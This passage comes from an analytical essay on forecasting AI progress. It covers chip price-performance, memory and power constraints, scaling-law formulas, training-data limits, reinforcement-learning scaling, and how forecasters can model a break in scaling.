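- power needs grew 2.0x (1.6–2.2x).

Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives a price-performance gain of about 1.3x a year, in line with the longer record for chips. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and adding one more large system could change some of its results. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Developers could therefore have done larger training runs on existing machines if they had been willing to give up other uses.

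### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors are the oldest source of improvement. They let chip makers fit more transistors on the same area, so a chip can do more arithmetic at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years among AI chips released from 2010 to 2023. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers have been shrinking transistors for decades, but they can't do so indefinitely, because the smallest features are approaching the size of individual atoms.

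Lower-precision arithmetic is a more limited source of speed gains. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. AI developers found that neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the count three times, which makes arithmetic about 8x faster. Even a one-bit format would add only two more halvings, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's formats.

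The 49% figure might not reflect the end of these gains, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score. But training compute counts operations whatever their precision, so shorter numbers have added doublings to operations per dollar that will not continue.

Specialised circuits have contributed at least as much as shorter numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, and since 2017 Nvidia's AI chips have had circuits, called tensor cores, that do little else. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic with these circuits runs about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. By the rule above, the shorter numbers account for about 4x of this, so the other 7.5x must come mostly from the circuits and related design changes.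 Designers can refine these circuits or build chips for narrower uses, but they can replace general-purpose arithmetic with specialised arithmetic only once.

Faster memory and faster links between chips help a chip run closer to its advertised speed, though they don't raise that speed. Nvidia's own links between H100s carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection. Designers can repeat these improvements by adding more memory and wider links, but both cost money and use power.

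### Advertised and achieved speed

Nearly all these trends use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. In training, chips typically achieve 20 to 70% of that speed, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide the work. They lose time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or repairs.

Memory is a growing bottleneck because its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, doubled only about every four years. Over ten years, chip speed in 32-bit arithmetic grew about 20x and bandwidth less than 6x. An H100 can do 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic but can fetch only 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it must do 300 operations per byte to stay fully busy. This is manageable in training because the chip uses each number many times. When a model writes text for one user, the chip fetches the whole model for every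 word or piece of a word and does only about one operation per byte, so it runs at roughly 1/300 of its peak speed. Companies therefore serve many users at once.

A forecast based on peak speed can therefore be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x. The estimate of agent capacity includes memory and links between chips, which evidently improved faster than arithmetic speed. In training, better use of chips can also add to growth for a while. Going from 30% to 60% of peak speed would double the useful compute per dollar, but less than one more doubling would then be possible.

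### Will the gains slow down?

The case for a slowdown is that chip makers are running out of several sources of improvement at about the same time. Transistors are approaching their minimum size, and the easy gains from using fewer bits per number are over. Energy per operation is also harder to reduce. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches falls with the square of the voltage. Chip makers used to lower the voltage with every generation, but since the mid-2000s they have had little room to do so because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages.

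Growth within a single number format gives some idea of how fast hardware would improve without the gains from shorter numbers. Pilz and colleagues cite rates of 1.28x a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38x a year for 16-bit arithmetic across AI chips in general. Both rates measure speed per chip, not per dollar, and the 16-bit rate still includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

Advanced packaging may replace some of the gains that smaller transistors used to provide. It joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory into one unit, so designers can build bigger chips and move data over shorter distances. But a package with twice as much silicon also costs more and uses more power, so packaging raises the speed of each chip more than it raises speed per dollar or per watt.

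New designs may help more. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip. Part of this gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than engineering, because the figures use what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charges its customers. The components of AI chips from four large designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, while buyers spent about $196 billion on the 24 chips in the price-performance data. The two figures cover slightly different chips, but competition could clearly lower prices a good deal, which would give a one-time improvement in price-performance.

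The most speculative reply is that AI might design better chips, as it does in Davidson's model, and so postpone a slowdown. But a better design would still take months to manufacture, and AI cannot remove the limits on transistor size.

The data so far contain no sign of a slowdown. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years, or 1.49x a year, the same as the recent rate. Growth of about 1.3x to 1.5x a year therefore seems likely until about 2030, leaving aside the effects of shortages. After that, the arguments for a slowdown deserve more weight, and forecasts should probably include rates well below 1.3x.

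Models represent physical limits as ceilings on price-performance, which either stop progress suddenly, as in Cotra's forecast, or slow it from the beginning, as in *GATE*. The table applies *GATE*'s rule to a trend that starts at 1.4x a year, holding everything else in the model fixed:

| Room for improvement at the start | Total gain after 10 years | Total gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 14x | 74x |
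| 100,000x (*GATE*'s default) | 18x | 160x |
| 10,000,000x | 21x | 250x |
| No ceiling | 29x | 840x |

The highest and lowest ceilings differ by a factor of 10,000, but the gains after 20 years differ only by a factor of about 3. Forecasts for the next two decades depend more on whether a model slows progress gradually or stops it suddenly than on exactly where the modeller puts the limit.

### Making enough chips

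The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Production of AI chips can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

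Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found in 2024 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in AI chip production. Silicon production was not the main obstacle, because the two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant type of chip. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for memory were similar. Epoch AI concluded that AI chip production would grow 30 to 100% a year, and that by 2030 one developer could probably use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

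So far, supply has kept up with this forecast. If the computing power added each quarter grows 2.5x a year and each new chip is about 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's, the number of chips added grows about 56% a year, near the middle of the 30 to 100% range. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If one developer can use a fifth of the world's chips for a training run, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents requires a world total of 500 million. The total would have to grow 2.4x a year to reach that level by the start of 2030, or 2.0x a year to reach it by the end of 2030. The recent rate of 2.5x is enough for either, if suppliers can sustain it.

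There are signs that chipmakers can keep up with demand for now. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. But supply may still fall short. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argued in May 2026 that a shortage was likely soon if trends continued, especially for AI agents that work through long documents and histories.

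The 2024 study was right that memory would be a bottleneck. It treated this as a limit on how many chips companies could make, but in 2026 the shortage also raised prices. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the market research firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027, to $957 billion, partly because memory is making them more expensive, an effect it calls "memflation". In April, Gartner thought meaningful relief was unlikely before late 2027. In October, its chief AI forecaster said high memory prices could last into 2030.

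### When memory cancels a year of progress

Suppose a server costs $400,000, of which $120,000 is memory. A year later, the manufacturer offers a new model that is 1.4 times as fast, with the same amount of memory and the same power consumption. The parts other than memory still cost $280,000, but memory prices have risen by a factor of 2.33, and the manufacturer passes on the increase without adding any profit.

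The memory now costs $280,000 and the server $560,000, which is 1.4 times the old price for 1.4 times the speed. A buyer with $560 million could once have bought 1,400 of the old servers, but can now buy 1,000 new ones, which together are as fast as the 1,400. Price-performance has not improved, but energy efficiency has risen by 40%, so the 1,000 servers need 29% less electricity than the 1,400 would have.

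In general, if memory makes up a share *s* of the server's price and speed grows by a factor *g*, the increase in memory prices that cancels the gain is

r = 1 + (g − 1)/s

With *g* at 1.4, memory prices have to triple to cancel a year's gain if memory is 20% of the price, but rise by only 80% if it is 50%. In the example, memory has become half of the price, so another 80% rise would cancel a second year's gain. New servers also usually have more memory than old ones, so a smaller price increase would be enough.

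Actual price rises may have been smaller than in this example. Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts in July because of a rise of about a fifth in chip-related costs. A rise of that size would leave a price-performance gain of 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17x. If memory prices later fell back to their old level, price-performance would quickly return to its earlier trend. If they stayed high without rising further, price-performance would grow at its old rate but stay below that trend. It is therefore better to treat a shortage as a delay, usually of months or a year or two, than as a change in the long-run growth rate.

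### Power and grid connections

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. If the growth in training compute continued, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected hardware to become four times as efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts.

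Developers could not repeat most of these savings in the 2030s. They can switch to 8-bit arithmetic only once, and according to the study, runs are unlikely to last more than a year because better methods would make a longer run obsolete. If compute grew another 5,000-fold and the only saving were a fourfold improvement in hardware efficiency, a training run would need 7,500 gigawatts. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity.

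The study projected that 1 to 5 gigawatts would be feasible at a single site by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, already had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s by mid-2026. The largest site's power would have to grow only about 1.46x a year to reach 5 gigawatts by mid-2030, well below the 2.0x a year that Pilz and colleagues measured. The top of the range therefore looks too low unless growth slows sharply. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend to 9 gigawatts in 2030 and thought that power would be the main obstacle to reaching it.

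A developer can also divide a training run among data centres in different regions. Each site processes part of a batch of data, and the sites exchange their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. A signal takes only about a tenth of a second to cross the United States and return, which is manageable according to the study. The study estimated that US data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, that the largest company would have a third of this, and that it could devote 80% of its share to one run. That would give a single run about 8 gigawatts, with a range of 2 to 45.

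Delays limit the supply of power more than money does. A gas-fired power plant costs about $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, while enough H100s to use a kilowatt cost more than $17,000. Power plants can be built in less than two years, but new US plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, and new transmission lines took about ten. Mondaq gives a wait of two to six years for a grid connection in 2026, which suggests that the queues have not become much shorter. Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating electricity next to the data centre. They have evidently found ways to keep building, since the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

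Electricity supply may still slow the growth of total computing power. If energy efficiency improves 1.35x a year, increasing computing power 2.5x a year takes about 1.85x as much electricity each year. According to The Decoder, the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. At that growth rate, they would need about 160 gigawatts by mid-2030. Epoch AI expected about 100 gigawatts for AI data centres in 2030. To stay within 100 gigawatts, growth in computing power would have to slow from 2.5x to about 2.25x a year.

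This result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's overview puts the power capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 at "roughly tens of gigawatts" and compares it with the peak demand of New York State. If the true figure was 30 gigawatts, growth in computing power would have to slow to about 1.8x a year.

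## Whether scaling laws will persist

More chips and electricity advance AI only if larger training runs keep producing better models. Forecasters usually base this assumption on scaling laws, which researchers fit to past training runs and extend to runs thousands of times larger.

### Two formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and fitted three formulas:

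L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D

L(C) = (C_c / C)^α_C

L is the prediction error, measured on text that the model did not train on. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For the sentence "I really like chocolate", an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), a tester would show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have an error of 0.69.

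N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the training compute, assuming the developer splits it optimally between a larger model and more data. N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that set the scale. The exponents are about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. Each formula holds only when the other inputs do not limit performance.

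With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Training compute has grown 4.2x a year, and at that rate halving the error would take almost ten years. If algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow 10.7x a year, it would take a little under six.

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the whole error counts as reducible. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one after training more than 400 models at DeepMind:

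L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra error from the model's finite size, and the last is the extra error from finite data. The fitted constants E, A and B are about 1.69, 406 and 411, and the fitted exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. If the developer chooses the best N and D for each budget, the reducible error, L − E, is proportional to compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), or −0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible error by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. These returns look much better than those in Kaplan's formula, but they apply only to the reducible part of the error. If the total error is 2.0, the reducible part is 0.31,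 and cutting that by 30% lowers the total by less than 5%.

### What "scaling will continue" can mean

People who say that scaling will continue may be making any of four claims:

- more compute keeps lowering prediction error along roughly the same curve
- lower error still brings useful ability
- developers have enough training data for larger runs
- reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time scale too.

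A forecast does not necessarily need all four claims to hold. For example, a developer who runs out of text might still get better results from reinforcement learning. But people often use evidence for one claim to support another, even though the claims have not strengthened or weakened together in recent years.

### Prediction error since GPT-3.5

In late 2024, many people thought the error curve was flattening. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described press reports that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus, writing that it had scaled as expected and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller model that was cheaper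 to serve.

Outsiders could not check either account until November 2026, when OpenAI released error figures for its own models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives their log-perplexity, which is another name for L, on a fixed set of code from the company's internal codebase. The probabilities below are calculated from the errors and are geometric averages:

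| Model or level | Error | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

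So the error was still falling in 2026, which is good evidence that pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) had not stopped producing improvements. It is much weaker evidence that the old formula still holds, because the plot shows error against date, not compute. Raschka says he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

The missing axis matters a great deal. With an exponent of 0.05, no floor and effective compute growing 10.7x a year, the error should have fallen by about 0.10 in the year after GPT-4. The fitted rate for the whole period was about a fifth of that. Most likely, OpenAI put its extra compute elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a drop at GPT-4.5, which was a larger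 model. GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did put its extra compute elsewhere, part of the fast drop in 2026 was catching up.

OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the work. It does not separate the effect of research from that of compute. A better training method lowers the error at every level of compute, so the curve could have shifted down even if the exponent changed.

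The measurement also has problems. OpenAI's later models use a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that the plot may not correct for this. If a model has an error of 0.91 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, an equally good model whose tokenizer splits the file into 950 longer tokens will have an error of 0.96, because each token is harder to guess. That difference is as large as two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the plot's shape could be an artefact of measurement, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

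OpenAI's test also consists entirely of code, so a developer who trains on more code will probably get a lower error on it even if the model improves less at everything else. Microsoft used the same test and tokenizer and got about the same error as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a useful check on whether OpenAI is a special case. For companies with other tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief suggests measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

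### From lower error to useful ability

Past reductions in error have brought large and surprising gains. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and models with error below 0.8 have shown major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels of error, and he does not know which will come next. A forecaster who predicts the error correctly may therefore still not know what the resulting model can do.

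A model with a lower error on unseen text can still be less useful. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, trained small models at home, and some had a lower error than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, but OpenAI's model still did better after training to follow instructions. These models are tiny by current standards, but something similar may happen with the most advanced ones. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Researchers at Google DeepMind make the related point, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low error does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

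Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but each one is only informative for a short time, because new models score near zero and then, within a few years, near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. (C and α have different meanings here than in the scaling laws.) The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

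A computer program finds the values that best match 1,324 known scores. Although the formula does not include dates or compute, the capability of the leading models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. The top score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, roughly twice as fast as before.

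From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points, while OpenAI's figures show that the error of the underlying base models barely changed. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. In 2026 the error fell seven times as fast, but the top score on the index kept rising at about 16 points a year, perhaps partly because companies release their best models late. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, it found that the company's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

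The exponent of the error curve is not a sound basis for calculating the future slope of the index. The index also summarizes many abilities in one number, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They add that extending the line does not account for what has been driving it, and that the line could easily bend if compute growth slowed.

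### Running out of text

Larger runs need more text as well as more chips. If training is most efficient at *r* tokens per parameter, then D = rN, and combining this with C = 6ND gives

D = √(r × C / 6)

A hundred times the compute therefore needs ten times the data. Hoffmann's experiments suggested that *r* is about 20, and Meta later found about 40 with its own data. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that *r* is now much higher, because leading models are sparse, meaning that only a small part of the network works on each token. Sparse models need less compute for the same error, but about three to six times as many tokens per active parameter. The essay's estimates for *r* are 120 for a moderately sparse model and 240 for a very sparse one. The formula then gives these requirements, in trillions of tokens:

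| Training compute | r = 20 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (possible on a 2026 system) | 115 | 280 | 400 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP (possible on a 2028 system) | 410 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The training sets that developers disclosed in early 2025 had 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion before filtering. One experiment found that training on the same text up to five times works nearly as well as training on up to five times as much new text. Forty trillion tokens used five times would therefore be about as useful as 200 trillion new ones, which is enough for a 2026 run at the lower ratio but not at the higher ones.

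Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a data shortage would raise a model's error. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the fitted constants imply that the best choice is about 1,500 trillion tokens, which brings the reducible error to 0.042. If the developer has only 200 trillion tokens and uses the remaining compute on a larger model, the reducible error is 0.050, about what it would be with enough data and a third of the compute. A larger model could reduce the error further, but not below the data term, which is 0.041 for 200 trillion tokens. A developer with enough data would get below that level with just 25% more compute. The exact numbers are not very reliable, since they extend the formula to about 100,000 times the compute of Hoffmann's largest run, but any formula of this form implies a minimum error that more compute can't reduce once the data stop growing.

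Selecting better text could move the limit. In an experiment the essay's author describes in the comments, a model trained twice on the better half of a dataset did better than one trained once on all of it. Another commenter suggests, however, that huge datasets may already contain the same ideas many times over, so repeating them would help less than it did in small experiments. The study of repetition used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, so it doesn't show whether this happens with much larger ones.

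Developers can also have models write training data. If a model only imitates earlier models' output, its mistakes tend to accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained this way over several generations lose the rare cases first, and those are what developers hope to get from more data. Synthetic data seems much more promising when something outside the model can check it, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. It can then contain correct solutions that no person has written down. History, law and everyday advice usually have no such check, so synthetic data may relieve the shortage in some fields but not others.

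The essay forecast that data would become scarce around 2026, but OpenAI's error fell faster that year than before, which counts somewhat against an early data limit. However, OpenAI does not disclose how much text it uses or how much of it is synthetic, and its test measures code, one of the fields where synthetic data should work best. The limit is harder to avoid for the training runs possible in 2028, which would need 410 trillion tokens even at the lowest ratio in the table.

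### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way can use much more compute at run time, because they produce long chains of reasoning before answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount each time either training or reasoning compute was multiplied by a given factor.

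*Slowdown After 2028* expressed doubt in 2025 that this would achieve much, suggesting that the training might mostly bring out abilities the base model already had. One piece of evidence came from tests that gave models multiple attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.

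For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model 2%. With 46 attempts, the base model solves slightly more than 60%, and with 100 attempts it solves 87%. The trained model is far more useful when nobody can tell which of the 100 answers is correct, but it cannot solve any problem that the base model could never solve.

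Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out one of the few large public studies of how the gains scale. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted this curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the share the model solves before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R_0 is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times that compute, and 59.6% at a hundred times. The early part of the largest run predicted the later part well, so reinforcement learning can be predictable. But the curve has a ceiling, and many of the technical choices tested changed only how quickly the model approached it.

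This ceiling applies to one base model and one set of problems, and a better base model or harder problems can raise it. Much like the sceptical essay, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out what pretraining has put into the model. OpenAI's mathematics results began when it moved to a base model with an error of about 0.76. On this view, reinforcement learning adds a large gain to each base model but cannot replace progress in pretraining for long. The public evidence fits that view reasonably well, although the laboratories have surely run much larger experiments than they have published.

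### Ord's argument about cost

Ord accepts that the scaling laws have held but argues that they are bad news. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes looks like steady progress but means that each equal step requires several times as much compute as the last. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes a million times as much compute. Recent progress has therefore depended on exponential growth in spending and would slow sharply if that growth stopped.

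The Capabilities Index is consistent with this, having risen linearly while compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown exponentially. If the index depends on effective compute, and effective compute grows 10.7x a year, a gain of 14 to 15 points has taken roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. A small reduction in error can bring a very valuable new ability, and OpenAI's account of its models supports this, so a common reply to Ord is that error is the wrong measure. But that reply concerns how much each step is worth, and the next step still requires several times as much compute.

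Ord also worries that companies would have to pay for much of the gain from reinforcement learning every time a model is used. A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all its users. A $1 billion training run adds ten cents to the cost of each request if the model serves 10 billion requests, and one cent if it serves 100 billion. If the model also needs $1 of reasoning per request, that dollar does not shrink as requests increase. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the longer reasoning it makes possible. From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

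Prices from August 2025 give some idea of how quickly costs can rise. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported these results on ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | $0.03 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 65.7% | $0.51 |

Each step costs about four times as much, and the second gains less than a third as much as the first. The three models also differ in size, so reasoning length explains only part of the difference.

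Epoch AI replied that the burden is less lasting than Ord suggests, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. It also considers the public data on reinforcement learning too thin to support firm conclusions about how it scales. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, an ability that first appears at *k* times an affordable price becomes affordable after

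log k / log f

years. With *k* at 100, this takes two years if costs fall tenfold a year and about four years if they fall threefold. In the August 2025 results, GPT-5 nearly matched Grok 4 at half the cost. In November 2026, OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 showed its models matching competitors' scores at far lower prices, though thezvi notes that OpenAI chose which benchmarks to show.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Falling costs soon make last year's best abilities cheap, which affects how widely AI spreads, but they do not make the newest abilities cheap when they first appear. If AI systems are to do a large share of AI research, millions of copies of the newest systems may be needed, which would make Ord's concern more serious. Forecasters should probably give separate dates for when a system can first do a task at any price and when it can do it more cheaply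 than a person.

Long reasoning also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discusses ordinary benchmark tables, which don't show how long each model was allowed to think. If this year's model scores higher than last year's but used ten times as much compute per task, some of the apparent progress comes from the extra compute.

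### Putting a possible break into a forecast

Modellers have three main ways to allow for scaling that gets worse. They can lower the exponent, add a ceiling, or give the method some probability of failing altogether. Take a forecast in which a capability arrives when prediction error has fallen to half its present level, with effective compute growing 12.6x a year:

| Assumption | Years until the capability arrives |
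|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.05, no floor | 5.5 |
| Exponent of 0.04, no floor | 6.8 |
| Exponent of 0.05, floor at 20% of today's error | 7.7 |
| Exponent of 0.05, floor at 40% of today's error | 14 |
| Exponent of 0.05, floor at 50% of today's error | Never |
| Exponent of 0.05, no floor, 20% chance of failure | 5.5 in 80% of runs, never in 20% |

Lowering the exponent lengthens the timeline proportionally. A cut from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the required compute from a million times today's to 34 million times, but rapid growth in compute makes up the difference in less than a year and a half. The effect is much larger in forecasting models that require a very small error. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the length of text a judge needs to tell an AI from an expert is inversely proportional to the reducible error. Increasing that length tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute if the exponent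 is 0.154, and about 200 million times if it is 0.12.

The rows with a floor show that a ceiling has a very large effect only when it is close to the requirement. A modeller who adds a floor also has to refit the exponent. Kaplan's 0.05 came from a formula without a floor, so it already includes some of the slowing that a floor would cause, and combining the two would count that part twice.

A probability of failure is the simplest choice and lets the modeller include problems that nobody has thought of. It also limits the final forecast, because if 20% of runs fail, the probability that the capability ever arrives cannot exceed 80%. A single probability does not specify when scaling stops working, so one alternative is a yearly risk of failure. At 5% a year, scaling has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and at 10% it has a 35% chance.

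A break in a scaling law may also be temporary. OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but progress continued because reasoning became the main source of gains. A forecast run in which pretraining stalls should perhaps include a delay, drawn from a range, before another method replaces it. AI history since GPT-3 suggests a short delay, but it contains only one clear case of such a replacement.

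### Why the past settles so little

Very different curves can look almost the same over the range that researchers have observed. Here the error starts at 1, and the second curve's exponent is chosen so that both agree after a thousandfold increase in compute:

| Compute | No floor, exponent 0.05 | Floor of 0.5, exponent 0.127 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
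| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Up to a thousand times the starting compute, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. The error reaches 0.5 at a million times the starting compute on the first curve, and never reaches it on the second. A laboratory that trains a series of models with the same method and data can measure differences of 0.02, but an outsider comparing models from different companies and years can't. Changes of tokenizer or training data have effects at least that large. OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its own test.

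Outsiders also can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that they had become both larger and more efficient over time, which leaves it unclear how much each change contributed to progress. If a forecaster attributes too much progress to compute, the fitted exponent will be too high, and a forecast in which algorithmic progress slows will be too optimistic.

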